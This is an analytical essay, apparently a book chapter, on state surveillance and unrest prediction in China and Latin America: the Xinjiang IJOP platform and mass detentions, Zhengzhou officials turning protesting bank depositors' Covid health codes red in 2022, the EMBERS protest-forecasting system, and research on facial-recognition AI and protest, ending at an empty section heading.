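Police in Xinjiang used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to pick out people for detention. Outsiders know more about it than about most Chinese police software because researchers and journalists have obtained a copy of the officers' app, secret bulletins about the platform's results, and lists of detainees.

Xinjiang, in north-west China, has almost 26 million people, about 45% of them Uyghurs, who are mostly Muslim. Nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese, died in riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, in 2009, and bombs went off at a railway station there in 2014. Three engineers who then worked for the Xinjiang government told Kang that officials blamed the riots on police failing to spot the danger signs. The region's police databases were unconnected, so the government set out to combine them with records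 from banks, railways and phone companies.

In March 2016 CETC, a state-owned military contractor, announced that it would build a program to flag unusual behaviour and predict terrorism. Human Rights Watch's *China: Big Data Fuels Crackdown in Minority Region* (2018) cites procurement notices for the platform from August 2016 onwards and names Kashgar, in the south, as apparently one of the first areas to use it regularly. Landasoft, which had once sold IBM's police software in China, supplied a program that one of its managers described as based on IBM's. Over the next two years, officials sent up to a million people, mostly Uyghurs and other Muslims, to camps that the government calls vocational training centres.

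### How a flag reached an officer

The best account of the platform's rules is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained version 2.1.2.7762 of the app, published on 20 November 2017, and asked Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer it. They recreated many of the screens and read the source code for others. They couldn't log in without a password, so they saw the questions the app showed officers but none of the answers. The central system that flagged people remained "largely a black box".

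Suppose a carpenter near Kashgar starts using much more electricity than usual. His case would go through five steps:

1. **Data.** The platform collects records from electricity meters, cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations and parcel deliveries, and links them to each person's identity card number. Officials who visit homes add details such as height, blood type and the colour of the family car. Some checkpoints also have "data doors" that secretly read the identifying codes of people's phones.
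2. **Rule.** The system compares the carpenter's consumption with what it treats as normal, and flags him.
3. **Task.** An officer receives an alert on the app with the dates of the unusual consumption and the meter reading.
4. **Report.** The officer visits and picks a reason from a menu: new household appliances, renovation, farming, tools "that have no reasonable domestic use", no explanation, or something else. The officer also states whether police should investigate further.
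5. **Decision.** Local officials and police combine the report with other information and decide whether to detain him. No prosecutor or court seems to take part.

A police officer might classify a carpenter's new electric saw as a household appliance or as a tool with no domestic use. That choice could decide whether the carpenter is detained, and the platform would then record it as a fact about him.

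Much of the platform seems to run on simple if-then conditions. If the person buying petrol isn't the car's registered owner, for example, an officer has to find out why. In another example, *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2019), one of four bulletins obtained by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), lists 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account at least three times with the same identity card. Officials had three days to report back on detentions.

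A security consultant told ICIJ that the platform was a machine-learning system and a "cybernetic brain". Yang (2019), in *The role of AI in China's crackdown on Uighurs*, was more sceptical, and wrote that AI helped to enter data through tools such as facial-recognition cameras. The known rules fit Yang's view better, since a spreadsheet could count accounts per identity card. But the central system may do things that the app doesn't show. By 2017, researchers from CETC and the Xinjiang police had published an article on using patterns of electricity use to predict how threatening a person is.

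### What counted as suspicious

The app's menu lists 36 types of people for special attention. A few have an understandable connection to violence, such as relatives of people who blew themselves up, or people who know how to weld and make explosives. Others include anyone who rarely uses the front door, avoids the neighbours, collects money for mosques "with enthusiasm" or takes no part in local government activities. Officers also had to record whether people used any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, Skype and iMessage. One man's phone had come with WhatsApp already installed. Police asked for a receipt and his wife sent him one, but the authorities took him to a camp soon afterwards.

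Some of the rules treated opposite behaviors as suspicious, so residents would have had trouble working out how to look harmless. A resident could attract attention by using WhatsApp on a smartphone or by giving up the smartphone, and by staying abroad too long or by coming home.

Human Rights Watch concluded that many, and perhaps most, of the behaviours had no clear relation to terrorism. They might still have helped predict violence, but testing that would require comparing rates of violence among people who did and didn't show each behaviour, and there is no public record of such a comparison.

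In some places, officials also gave people a score out of 100 and deducted points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55 years old, or being Uyghur. About 97% of the residents of Hotan prefecture are Uyghur, so the deduction for being Uyghur would have lowered nearly everyone's score there and been almost useless for identifying who was dangerous.

### Detentions that lead to more flags

Detaining one person could bring others under suspicion, even if they had done nothing new. The app prompted officers to investigate relatives of people held for endangering security, and even relatives of people who had gotten a new phone number. A former detainee whom Human Rights Watch calls Nur said that his family's identity cards had set off checkpoint alarms ever since police took him away.

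The platform also sent officers to investigate when it lost track of someone's identity card. The explanations they could choose from included "subjected to political education" and "subjected to criminal detention". In those cases, an officer had to investigate because the state itself had detained the card's holder.

Investigating detainees' relatives creates a feedback loop even if no algorithm learns from the data. Suppose each detention puts four relatives under investigation, and officials detain one in four of the people they investigate. Each detention then leads on average to one more, and the campaign can continue indefinitely without any new sign of violence. If officials detain half, the number of new detentions doubles each round until there are no more relatives to investigate.

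### One week in June 2017

The clearest figures on the platform's results come from *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14*, one of the leaked bulletins ICIJ published in 2019. It records that the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017.

| What happened to them | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training", meaning the camps | 15,683 | 64.2% |
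| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 1.7% |

Officials couldn't find many of the 5,508. Some had moved, and others had died while someone else kept using their documents. But officials also described public employees and university students as "difficult to handle", so the group may include people they could find but hesitated to detain. Officials locked up 87% of the people outside this group.

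The 87% figure, which the software's supplier might have presented as a success rate, doesn't show that the flags were right, because officials detained people in response to the flags. If the platform had flagged people at random and officials had trusted it just as much, the rate would have been equally high. Kang reports that superiors told officers that "computers cannot lie" and that the people listed were "absolutely correct" targets.

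The results also differed greatly between prefectures:

| Prefecture | Flagged | Sent to camps | Criminally detained | Share locked up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 542 | 92% |
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | None listed | 68% |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 79 | 58% |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 737 | 85 | 32% |

The prefectures' figures for people flagged add up to 200 more than the bulletin's total. A flagged person in Hotan was almost three times as likely to be locked up as one in Kizilsu. The people flagged in Kizilsu may have been less suspicious by the platform's own rules, or more of them may have been away. But a difference this large probably also reflects how eager local officials were to detain people, which is not evidence of how dangerous those people were.

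In a 2019 policy paper, the government reported arresting 12,995 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. By comparison, in a single week officials in four prefectures locked up 16,389 people whom the platform had flagged. The government would answer that the camps were for minor cases and for prevention, which would mean that most of the people it detained weren't terrorists even by its own broad definition.

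Zhu Hailun, then Xinjiang's top security official, wrote on the bulletin that prefecture leaders should quickly "increase the intensity of examinations". The bulletin criticizes officials for neglecting checks or doing them badly, and describes people who were hard to check as "risks within risks". It doesn't address whether the platform had flagged the wrong people.

### The reasons on two lists of detainees

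Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses a leaked spreadsheet of over 2,000 people, all apparently Uyghurs, from one part of Aksu prefecture. The spreadsheet, titled "List of IJOP Trainees" after the platform's initials, gives a short reason for each detention. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on it. Human Rights Watch also called a foreign phone number on the list and reached the sister of a detained woman it calls Ms. T. The platform had flagged Ms. T for "links to sensitive countries" after she received four calls from that number in March 2017.

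The authorities gave "terrorism" or "extremism" as the reason for only about 10% of the people on the list. They didn't accuse anyone in this group of committing, supporting or plotting violence. About a fifth of them had allegedly downloaded or shared banned material, and the others were related to someone accused of doing so or to someone police had detained for terrorism or extremism. The rest of the list includes a man who hadn't paid rent on his land, a man who had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s, people who had repeatedly switched off their phones, and people whom officials distrusted because they were born after 1980.

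The list covers people in camps, and police would probably have sent anyone they suspected of an attack to the criminal courts. The list therefore can't show that the platform never flagged a violent person. It is much better evidence about the people in the camps, who made up most of those detained in June 2017.

In *The Karakax List*, Zenz (2020) studied a similar document from a county in Hotan. It covers 311 detainees, all of whom had relatives abroad, and the UN human rights office considers it highly likely to be authentic (OHCHR, 2022). The reasons for detention include having too many children, wearing a veil, and applying for a passport but not leaving the country.

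The Karakax List also shows how officials decided whom to release. They reviewed each detainee's family, neighbours and religious upbringing, and eventually recommended about three-quarters for release, often because "no other issues" had come up. Under a 2017 manual for the camps, staff also had to check the platform for new problems with the detainee or the family before releasing anyone, so a cousin's phone call to Turkey could have counted against a detainee.

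### Arrest quotas and safe answers

An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that officers at first detained people who had spread terrorism videos, sent money to a banned group or taken part in riots. Once officers had quotas, the official said, "we began to arrest people randomly", including drunkards, people who argued with their neighbours and people who were lazy. Officers accused them all of being extremists.

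Other witnesses support the official's account of quotas. Kang heard about them from Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher whom officials put in charge of collecting information on her building, and from five other former officers and administrators. Some former detainees told OHCHR that officials said they had been detained to meet a quota. None of this establishes how large the quotas were or how many arrests they caused, and only that one official describes picking people at random.

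The same official described how officers later got through the platform's constant checks. If the system had lost track of a villager, they went to his home and asked, "these last few days you were working the fields? You didn't go anywhere?" If he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine. The officers were tired, and they couldn't have finished the work if they had taken every check seriously.

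The app gave officers another reason to hurry. A screen called "my score" rated their progress with their tasks, and another let their superiors track it. Grid workers under event quotas face similar pressure, but these officers could also end up in a camp. Kang describes a young policeman who had sent many people to the camps before the platform flagged him too. Leading questions were a sensible way for a frightened officer to finish the job, because he would have the villager's answer on record if the villager turned out to be dangerous.

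Arrest quotas and safe answers corrupt the record in opposite directions. Quotas add extremists who don't exist, while safe answers hide any who do. Suppose two of the 1,000 adults in a village are planning an attack:

- **First year.** Officers have to arrest 50 people. They pick drinkers, quarrelsome neighbours and people nobody will defend, and happen to catch one of the plotters. The record shows 50 extremists, 49 of them invented.
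- **Second year.** The platform sends officers 200 checks, one of them on the remaining plotter. They close every case with a leading question. The record shows no extremists, although one is still at large.

The formula used for grid workers' logs gives 2 × 0.5 + 49 = 50 for the first year and 1 × 0 + 0 = 0 for the second. A superior would see extremism disappear within a year and might well conclude that the arrests had worked.

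Training a model on data from both years wouldn't cancel out the two kinds of error, because they affect different people. The model would learn from the first year that drinking and arguing are signs of extremism, and from the second that dropping out of sight is harmless, though a careful plotter might do that. The errors also matter without any training. The June 2017 bulletin ordered officials to enter "unreliable people" into the platform for continued tracking, so someone arrested to fill a quota could keep setting off alarms after release.

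The platform also had ordinary technical faults. Kang found emails in which Landasoft's engineers rushed to fix a bug so that hundreds of people wrongly rated as high-risk could be released. A former police officer who checked identity cards found that cameras often misidentified people. Fixing bugs in the software could not correct a false confession of extremism, however. When Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist whom the platform flagged for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan, asked what she had done wrong, an officer handed her a confession and shouted at her to sign it.

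### The government's defence and the UN assessment

The Xinjiang government told Kang that it uses surveillance to prevent terrorism and crime, respects people's privacy and legal rights, and doesn't target any ethnic group. China's embassy in London called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". An expert on classified Chinese documents who examined them for ICIJ judged them "very authentic". OHCHR concluded that some of the leaked material from Xinjiang was very likely genuine, couldn't verify the rest, and based no finding on leaked documents alone.

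The government's main argument is that its approach worked. It counts thousands of terrorist attacks in Xinjiang between 1990 and 2016 and none since. Outsiders can't easily check this because the government controls information about violence in the region, but attacks may well have fallen sharply.

Even so, the drop can't show that the platform flagged the right people. During the same period, the authorities recruited nearly 100,000 officers, built more than 7,000 police outposts and confiscated many people's passports. They also detained so many people that they would have caught some future attackers by chance. Detaining a million people at random from Xinjiang's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims would have caught about one in 13 of the future attackers in that population. To show that the platform could predict attackers, the government would need to show that it did better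 than random selection.

OHCHR examined the official lists of signs of extremism that underlie the campaign, not the platform's code. It found no apparent basis in evidence for linking the signs to terrorism or violent extremism, and warned that many might simply be religious practice or personal choice. It also interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in Xinjiang's facilities since 2016. The government says people could leave the centres freely, but none of the former detainees said they could.

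The UN human rights office (OHCHR) concluded in an assessment that China's actions in Xinjiang "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity", as quoted in The Rights Practice's *Joint Statement on Second Anniversary of UN OHCHR Assessment* (2024). China replied that the assessment "distorts China's laws and policies", according to WorldECR (2022), a publication on export controls.

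The platform looks like a severe specification failure if judged by the government's stated aim of targeting terrorists "with precision". Officials earned credit for acting on flags, and they detained people for calling a sister or visiting their parents. But the aim may have been different. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst who studies China's use of data for social control, told ICIJ that the unpredictability was deliberate, because people are more afraid when they don't know what will get them into trouble. Human Rights Watch likewise describes the camps as holding people until the authorities were sure of their loyalty.

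The platform probably succeeded if it was meant to create fear. But random arrests and scripted answers would have made its records as unreliable for identifying who was loyal as they were for finding terrorists.

### What is known since 2020

The government says it closed the training centres in 2019. Satellite images examined by Zenz show that fences and watchtowers were removed from three camps in Karakax in the first half of that year. But many of the release decisions on the Karakax List sent people to work in industrial parks, and former detainees remained under close watch. Ms. T's sister heard that Ms. T was working in a factory and could go home only at weekends.

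The platform outlasted the main wave of detentions. By 2020, according to Human Rights Watch, officials were also using its data to vet applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes, choose model party members, and check buyers and sellers of second-hand cars. In Turpan, they used it to select politically reliable people for factory work in other parts of China. A flag that began as a reason for a police visit could now affect whether someone got a job or government help, even if an officer had entered it in 2017 to meet a quota.

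CETC has also built a platform with the same name outside Xinjiang, in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, which has China's highest concentration of Hui Muslims. A procurement document from January 2020 puts the cost at 281 million yuan, or about $43 million. Human Rights Watch couldn't establish how the city uses the system. Liu Yuliang, a former civil servant in Xinjiang who left China in 2024, told Kang that every city was copying the Xinjiang model. He had seen new cameras and checkpoints around his home in eastern China, but these alone don't show that police there detain people under the same rules.

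After a visit to China and talks with the authorities, OHCHR said in August 2024 that "many problematic laws and policies remain in place", as reported in WorldECR's *UN OHCHR on China* (2024). It is unclear whether the platform still sends officers to people's homes, whether its rules have changed since the 2017 version of the app, or whether anyone has removed the extremists whom officers invented to fill their quotas.

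## Red health codes for bank depositors in Henan in 2022

In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, turned the Covid health codes of 1,317 rural bank customers red. The banks had frozen their savings, and many of the customers had come to the city to protest or were planning to. Nobody had found them to be infected. Officials chose whom to target and staff changed the codes by hand, without any model having predicted a protest. Unlike the Xinjiang platform, which was built for policing, the health code was an automated risk label meant for disease control, and officials used it to limit the size of a protest.

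### Frozen savings

Four rural banks in Henan shut down their online banking on 18 April 2022, saying they were upgrading their systems, and then stopped cash withdrawals at the counter too. Police later said a "criminal gang" had effectively controlled the banks since 2011 and moved money out through fictitious loans. Estimates of the number of customers affected ranged from 400,000 to a million. A 2024 Reuters report carried by Asia Financial puts the number at about 600,000 and the fraud at $4.2 billion.

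Many of the customers had chosen the banks for their high interest rates and lived in other provinces, so they had to travel to protest. In late May hundreds of them gathered outside the banking regulator's office in Zhengzhou but achieved nothing, according to a CNN report carried by the American television station KTVZ. They planned another protest for Monday 13 June.

### How a code got its colour

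China introduced health codes in 2020, and provinces and cities ran their own versions. Chongqing's 2021 rules describe a code that software generates automatically from a person's identity, self-reported information and current health data. A green code let its holder use trains, shops and offices, while a red one meant quarantine.

The Shanghai government's *Shanghai updates rules for health code colors* (2022) assigns red codes to people who test positive, suspected cases, their contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and arrivals from abroad or high-risk areas. People who had missed the city's mass testing got a yellow code, so the colours measured obedience as well as infection risk.

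Automatic matching makes mistakes, so staff needed a way to correct them. Fujian Daily (2022) advised anyone wrongly given a red code to report it to their neighbourhood, where staff would check the facts and change the colour. This is sensible, but someone with the power to correct a code can usually also give a red code to a person who should have a green one.

In Zhengzhou, stability officials were well placed to use the health code because one of them also helped run the city's epidemic response. Feng Xianbin headed the "social control guidance" department of the city's epidemic headquarters. He was also executive deputy head of the city party's political and legal affairs commission, which has its own stability maintenance department. The health code could help him contain infections or prevent unrest.

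### Green on departure, red on arrival

A man from Hubei surnamed Liu registered on 11 June to travel to Henan, and his health code was red the next morning. *China bank protest stopped by health codes turning red, depositors say* (Tham, 2022) reports that the same thing happened to Wang Qiong in Wuhan, who said police had taken her details at a protest in April. Other depositors reached Zhengzhou with green codes, which turned red when they scanned the QR code required to enter a venue. Members of one WeChat group counted more than 200 people blocked in this way.

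The pattern was hard to explain by infection. Three depositors told Tham they knew people with no money in the banks who had registered for the same journey and whose codes had stayed green. Two others, who had travelled with their families, said only their own codes had changed.

One depositor with a negative Covid test scanned a code at Zhengzhou railway station, and his health code turned red. According to the South China Morning Post's *Fears of data abuse as Chinese health code turns red*, police took him to a university library, where he joined about ten other depositors. Staff from the banking regulator tried to persuade them to go home, and police eventually escorted him back. The police probably did not think the depositors were infectious, since they gathered them in one room.

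### Three explanations in nine days

The epidemic office in Zhengzhou's Erqi district gave the first official explanation, saying that only people who had failed to report their arrival three days ahead got red codes. Two depositors told Sixth Tone that they had reported on time and still got red codes (*Henan Bank Depositors Slam Gov't Response to Red Health Code Saga*, 2022). Staff in Henan then suggested that the database had errors. Staff at Zhengzhou's 12345 hotline told Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that the codes had not come from the city level and that the city could do nothing about them.

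By then the story was national news, and even Hu Xijin, the newspaper's former editor-in-chief, called any use of the codes beyond Covid prevention a clear violation. Many depositors' codes turned green again on 14 June. On 22 June the city's discipline inspection authorities announced that Zhengzhou officials had been responsible after all. Feng and his deputy had made the decision "without authorization" and told three others to carry it out. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* gives their posts and penalties:

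| Person | Post | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Feng Xianbin | Head of the social control department | Dismissed from party and government posts |
| Zhang Linlin | Deputy head of the department, and head of the city's Communist Youth League | Serious party warning and demotion |
| Chen Chong | Official responsible for managing health codes | Serious demerit |
| Zhao Yong | Stability maintenance official | Demerit |
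| Yang Yaohuan | Deputy manager of the city's big-data company | Demerit |

A demerit is a formal mark on an official's record. A Shanghai lawyer quoted in Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* pointed out that these were internal party punishments and that any legal liability had yet to be decided. The announcement didn't explain how the officials got the names of the banks' customers.

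Of the 1,317 people, 446 had scanned a venue code in Zhengzhou, and the other 871 were elsewhere and had scanned a Zhengzhou code that someone sent them, according to Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code system* (2022). Some of the 871 were planning to travel, but others may only have wanted to see whether their code would change. This suggests that staff had marked a list of customers and that a scan then triggered the red code, though Liu's code changed after he had only registered. Either way, the officials treated everyone on the list as a possible protester, which required no forecasting.

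It is unclear whether anyone above Feng knew. Henan was running a "three zeros" campaign for zero petitions, zero incidents and zero cases, and an October 2022 report in the Zhengzhou city press describes a platform that linked the campaign's police, petition and emergency teams. Protesters later carried banners blaming the campaign. The campaign would have given city officials a motive, but no document linking it to the red codes seems to have surfaced.

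### A smaller crowd with the same losses

The relation between real and recorded numbers applies here with slightly different terms:

visible protesters = people who want to protest × share who can gather

Suppose 500 depositors wanted to protest on 13 June and red codes stopped 400 of them, leaving a crowd of 100. The crowd would be the same size if the banks had repaid 400 depositors and the other 100 had travelled freely to the protest. A superior who judged Zhengzhou by the size of its crowds couldn't tell which had happened, but Feng's department would know because it was responsible for the red codes.

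The deposits stayed frozen throughout. After about three months, Sixth Tone interviewed 30 depositors, several of whom could no longer pay relatives' medical bills. In two cases the relatives had died after losing access to care. A red code added to these losses by preventing the holder from traveling and, in many cases, from working. Liu feared that his child would have to miss school.

Giving depositors red codes was signal suppression, with the same purpose as intercepting petitioners on their way to Beijing. Retrievers have to find petitioners one at a time in a station, but health codes let two officials and a company manager restrict more than a thousand people across several provinces. The codes were also enforced by people who knew nothing about the banks. A guard at a shopping centre in Shandong who turned away a customer with a red code was following the Covid rules correctly.

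The false codes also made red codes a less reliable sign of infection risk. On 24 June a national health official, Lei Zhenglong, said that China had averaged 28 new local infections a day over the previous three days. Wrongly marking 1,317 people as high risk is a large error when infections are that rare, although the figures aren't directly comparable because red codes also went to contacts of infected people. A model trained on Zhengzhou's red codes to find likely outbreaks might have learned to treat customers of rural banks as a danger to public health.

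### A rule that already existed

At a State Council (2022) press conference, a reporter asked Lei about the red codes. He replied that local governments must not widen the use of health codes without permission, and that changing anyone's code for reasons unrelated to the epidemic was absolutely forbidden. The National Health Commission had sent Reuters much the same answer on 16 June.

Neither statement was really new. China Daily's *Depositors seeing red in Henan as probe made into possible bank fraud*, published before the punishments, says central rules already limited the codes to epidemic control. Feng's department had ignored a clear rule, so repeating it would help only if officials now expected to be caught. Lei didn't mention any technical safeguard, such as requiring a test result or a contact record before staff could turn a code red.

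### Red again in July

Two weeks later, on 7 and 8 July, the health codes of depositors in several provinces turned red again. *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* (Feng Hao, 2022) reports that some saw a message saying Henan had rated their health risk as high. Jia Mei, a homemaker in Shandong who hadn't left her city, called the Zhengzhou hotline, and her code turned green within minutes. One depositor said that around 400 people had been planning to arrive in Zhengzhou on 8 July.

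Zhengzhou's big-data bureau blamed "technical issues" during a system upgrade the night before and said it had fixed them by 8 a.m., according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). The timing made depositors suspicious. The bureau may have been telling the truth, but a random fault would be unlikely to pick out customers of the same few banks. The upgrade may have restored old entries from June. If so, nobody intended the second round, but staff had left the list of depositors in the system after the punishments.

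Two days later, on Sunday 10 July, more than 1,000 depositors gathered outside the Zhengzhou branch of the central bank. Some came as early as 4 a.m. to avoid being intercepted. Gan's *China crushes mass protest by bank depositors demanding their life savings back* describes the protest as the depositors' largest yet. Shortly after 11 a.m., security officers charged up the steps, beat people who resisted, and put protesters on buses to hotels, schools and factories around the city.

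The July protest is good evidence that the grievance had survived the red codes, but much weaker evidence that blocking people in June made the July crowd bigger. By then the depositors had gone another month without their money, and one of the banks had reportedly just removed the withdrawal and transfer functions from its app. The scandal had also brought them public sympathy and had probably made the codes riskier for officials to use. Any of these could have brought more people out. This case also can't show how often suppression succeeds, because news coverage favours suppressed protests that return, and those that never return may leave no trace.

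### Repayments and the end of the codes

Late on Monday 11 July, the provincial regulator said that customers with up to 50,000 yuan in the banks would start getting their money back that Friday. It excluded money linked to crime for the time being. The crowd probably hastened the announcement. But Hong Kong Free Press' *China banks to repay some customers after mass protests* (2022) reports that neighbouring Anhui announced repayments for one of its banks on the same day, after online complaints and press coverage, so a wider plan may already have been under way.

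Over the following weeks the authorities raised the limit in steps until it reached 500,000 yuan at the end of August. In mid-2024 more than 1,000 people were still waiting, according to sources cited in the Reuters report. More than a dozen of them had protested in Zhengzhou that February, and police were still holding three of them four months later. Five people connected to the fraud had received prison sentences of 14.5 to 16.5 years.

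Detentions like these may well have kept some people at home in 2024. But if the true numbers are close to "more than a dozen" protesters and "more than 1,000" unpaid depositors, roughly one in a hundred of those depositors protested, compared with about one in 600 of all those affected in July 2022. The crowd was much smaller even though the people still owed money were probably more likely to protest. The obvious explanation is that repayment had left far fewer people with a reason to come.

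China abandoned its zero-Covid policy in December 2022, and people no longer needed a green code to enter most places. Some local governments kept their apps for other services. Lei's rule is little help in deciding what those apps may be used for now, because it only banned uses unrelated to epidemic control, which is no longer the apps' purpose.

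## Unrest forecasts built on news and social media

Researchers who measure unrest from the news can avoid the most obvious conflict of interest in police and petition records, which is that a county official may lose a promotion over a riot. Newspapers lose nothing by reporting one. But the news also captures only some unrest, because reporters miss small protests in remote places and governments can keep some stories out of print.

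### How EMBERS made a forecast

EMBERS was a system that began forecasting civil unrest in ten Latin American countries in November 2012. Researchers at Virginia Tech and several other universities and companies built it with money from IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. It issued about 40 warnings a day, each with a date, a city, a cause, a group of likely protesters and a probability. Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues (2014), in *'Beating the news' with EMBERS*, describe five models that ran side by side:

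- The **planned-protest model** searched news, blogs, tweets and Facebook event pages for phrases like "plan to strike" near a future date.
- The **volume model** counted protest-related words and combined the counts with exchange rates, use of the anonymity software Tor, and databases of events that software extracts from the news.
- The **query-expansion model** started from a few words such as "protest" and added whatever other words Twitter users were writing alongside them. In Venezuela in 2014 it picked up protests over a shortage of toilet paper.
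- The **cascade model** measured how far and how fast a topic spread between Twitter users.
- The **baseline model** ignored current events. If the same kind of protest, by the same group, in the same place and on the same weekday, had happened at least twice in three months, it predicted another.

Analysts at MITRE, a non-profit contractor, created the labels by reading the main newspapers in each country and coding every protest they found. The EMBERS researchers took no part. A gang that stopped buses to extort money from their owners didn't count as civil unrest, but people demonstrating against the government's failure to control the gang did.

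MITRE had no reason to want a low count, but a correct warning would look like a false alarm if no newspaper covered the march it predicted. Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose Latin America partly because it has frequent protests and good news coverage, so the same method could work much worse elsewhere.

### What counted as a correct forecast

A program matched warnings to reported protests and gave each pair a quality score:

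quality = date score + place score + type score + group score

Each part runs from 0 to 1. The date score falls by one-seventh of a point for each day of error. The place score gives a third of a point each for the right country, state and city. The type score similarly gives partial credit for the right cause and for correctly forecasting whether the protest was violent. The group score is either 1 or 0.

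If EMBERS predicted that teachers would protest peacefully over pay in Rio de Janeiro on 10 June, and teachers did so in São Paulo on 12 June, the forecast would score 5/7 + 1/3 + 1 + 1 = 3.05. The system's average in one month around the start of 2014 was 3.11, so a roughly average forecast could have the wrong city and the wrong day. The researchers also tried a stricter rule that matched forecasts only to protests within 300 km of the predicted place, which would have ruled out matching this forecast to the São Paulo protest.

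Lead time was the time from the warning to the newspaper report, not to the protest. A warning could count even if it came after the crowd had gathered, as long as it came before the day of the article. This probably mattered little for most warnings, because the average lead was more than a week by the second year.

Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, compare the results with IARPA's targets:

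| Measure | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Target for month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lead time | 3.9 days | 7.5 days | 9.8 days | 7 days |
| Average quality, out of 4 | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Recall (share of reported protests that a warning matched) | 80% | 65% | 79% | 80% |
| Precision (share of warnings that matched a reported protest) | 59% | 94% | 87% | 80% |

These are good results for forecasts sent out in advance and scored by outsiders, but they were partly due to protests occurring regularly. In the early 2014 evaluation, the baseline model's warnings had an average quality score of 3.0, close to the figure for the whole system. A similar method that projected the past three months forward did about as well as EMBERS in ordinary months such as November 2013. EMBERS did clearly better in months with unusually large uprisings, scoring about half a point higher on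 quality.

### The protests it missed

In June 2013, a rise in bus fares from 3 to 3.20 reais set off the largest protests in Brazil's recent history. The 2014 paper presents EMBERS's forecasts of the protests' growth and decline as a success. The 2016 paper still lists the forecast of their growth among the successes but reports that the system missed their start. Once the protests were under way, organisers announced marches openly, and the planned-protest model produced about 68% of the alerts.

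The system probably couldn't have predicted the start of the protests, because anger about corruption and public services was old and governments often raise fares. Muthiah and colleagues say the difficulty with spontaneous protests is telling which events will trigger them.

Some later misses came from the more ordinary problem of recognising dates. EMBERS forecast a nationwide protest in Mexico on 1 December 2014 but failed to predict which cities would take part or how large it would be. Protesters were using the hashtag #1Dmx, which the software couldn't recognise as a date. In March 2015, when about a million Brazilians demonstrated against their president, the planned-protest model was performing poorly because the team's translation of the rules for recognising dates from Spanish into Portuguese didn't work well enough.

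EMBERS also depended heavily on people writing openly about their plans. When the researchers removed social media from its inputs, recall fell by a third. A government that arrests people for such posts would lose much of this information.

Muthiah and colleagues accept that non-democratic governments could abuse such forecasts, but they also see possible benefits. A government with early warning might settle a grievance before people protest. Rulers who learned how unhappy people were might negotiate a transition to democracy instead of fighting one. Both outcomes depend on the government using the warning to address the complaint, and a warning that prevented a protest in this way would count as a false alarm.

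### How forecasting has changed

EMBERS dates from when forecasters relied on keyword lists and Twitter. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (2026), a study of roadblocks in Bolivia, describes a move towards hybrid systems, in which a statistical model captures the regular pattern and text-processing software helps explain departures from it. Some researchers now use large language models to reason about the context of a conflict. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) covers large-scale training of such models for forecasting, and *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) covers gaps in their knowledge of different conflict zones. These gaps are likely to be largest where there is little news coverage, which is also where newspaper-based labels would be least reliable.

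Simpler models remain useful when there is little data. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) used two methods that combine many decision trees, because deep learning needs more examples than one short uprising provides. The models forecast the next day's protest activity well, and recent, visible brutality by the state was the best predictor. But the uprising had already begun, so their success doesn't show that anyone could have predicted its first day. EMBERS failed to make that kind of prediction in Brazil.

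### Does facial recognition reduce protest in China?

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues used news reports to study the effect of surveillance. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news articles around the world. They combined these with almost three million government contracts, including 28,023 public-security contracts with firms that make facial-recognition AI.

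Comparing places with more and less AI would be misleading, because police buy it where there has been unrest, and it could look as if the AI were causing the protests. The researchers used the weather to avoid this problem. On a day when there is unrest somewhere in China, thunder or heavy rain in a particular prefecture can affect whether people there join in. Police purchases don't affect the weather, so differences in unrest caused by the weather are closer to those in an experiment.

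The first analysis tested whether unrest leads to purchases of facial-recognition AI. A prefecture with one standard deviation more unrest than usual bought about 0.20 standard deviations more of it in the next quarter. A standard deviation measures how widely figures typically vary. Using only unrest linked to the weather raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

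They then tested whether the AI worked by comparing how much unrest the same kind of weather produced in prefectures with different amounts of police AI. One standard deviation more police AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter, so weather that would normally have led to four extra episodes would lead to three. Cameras alone did not reduce the effect, but AI and cameras together reduced it by about half.

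The evidence for this second effect is weaker than for the first. In the simplest analysis, it is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds, though it gets stronger when the researchers account for population. Although the weather was random, AI wasn't randomly assigned to police forces, and those that bought it may have adopted other methods at the same time. The researchers did rule out some other explanations. AI bought by bodies such as public hospitals and schools made no clear difference to unrest, so the effect probably doesn't just reflect well-run places buying more technology. Accounting for police hiring didn't change the result.

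### Fewer protests or less discontent?

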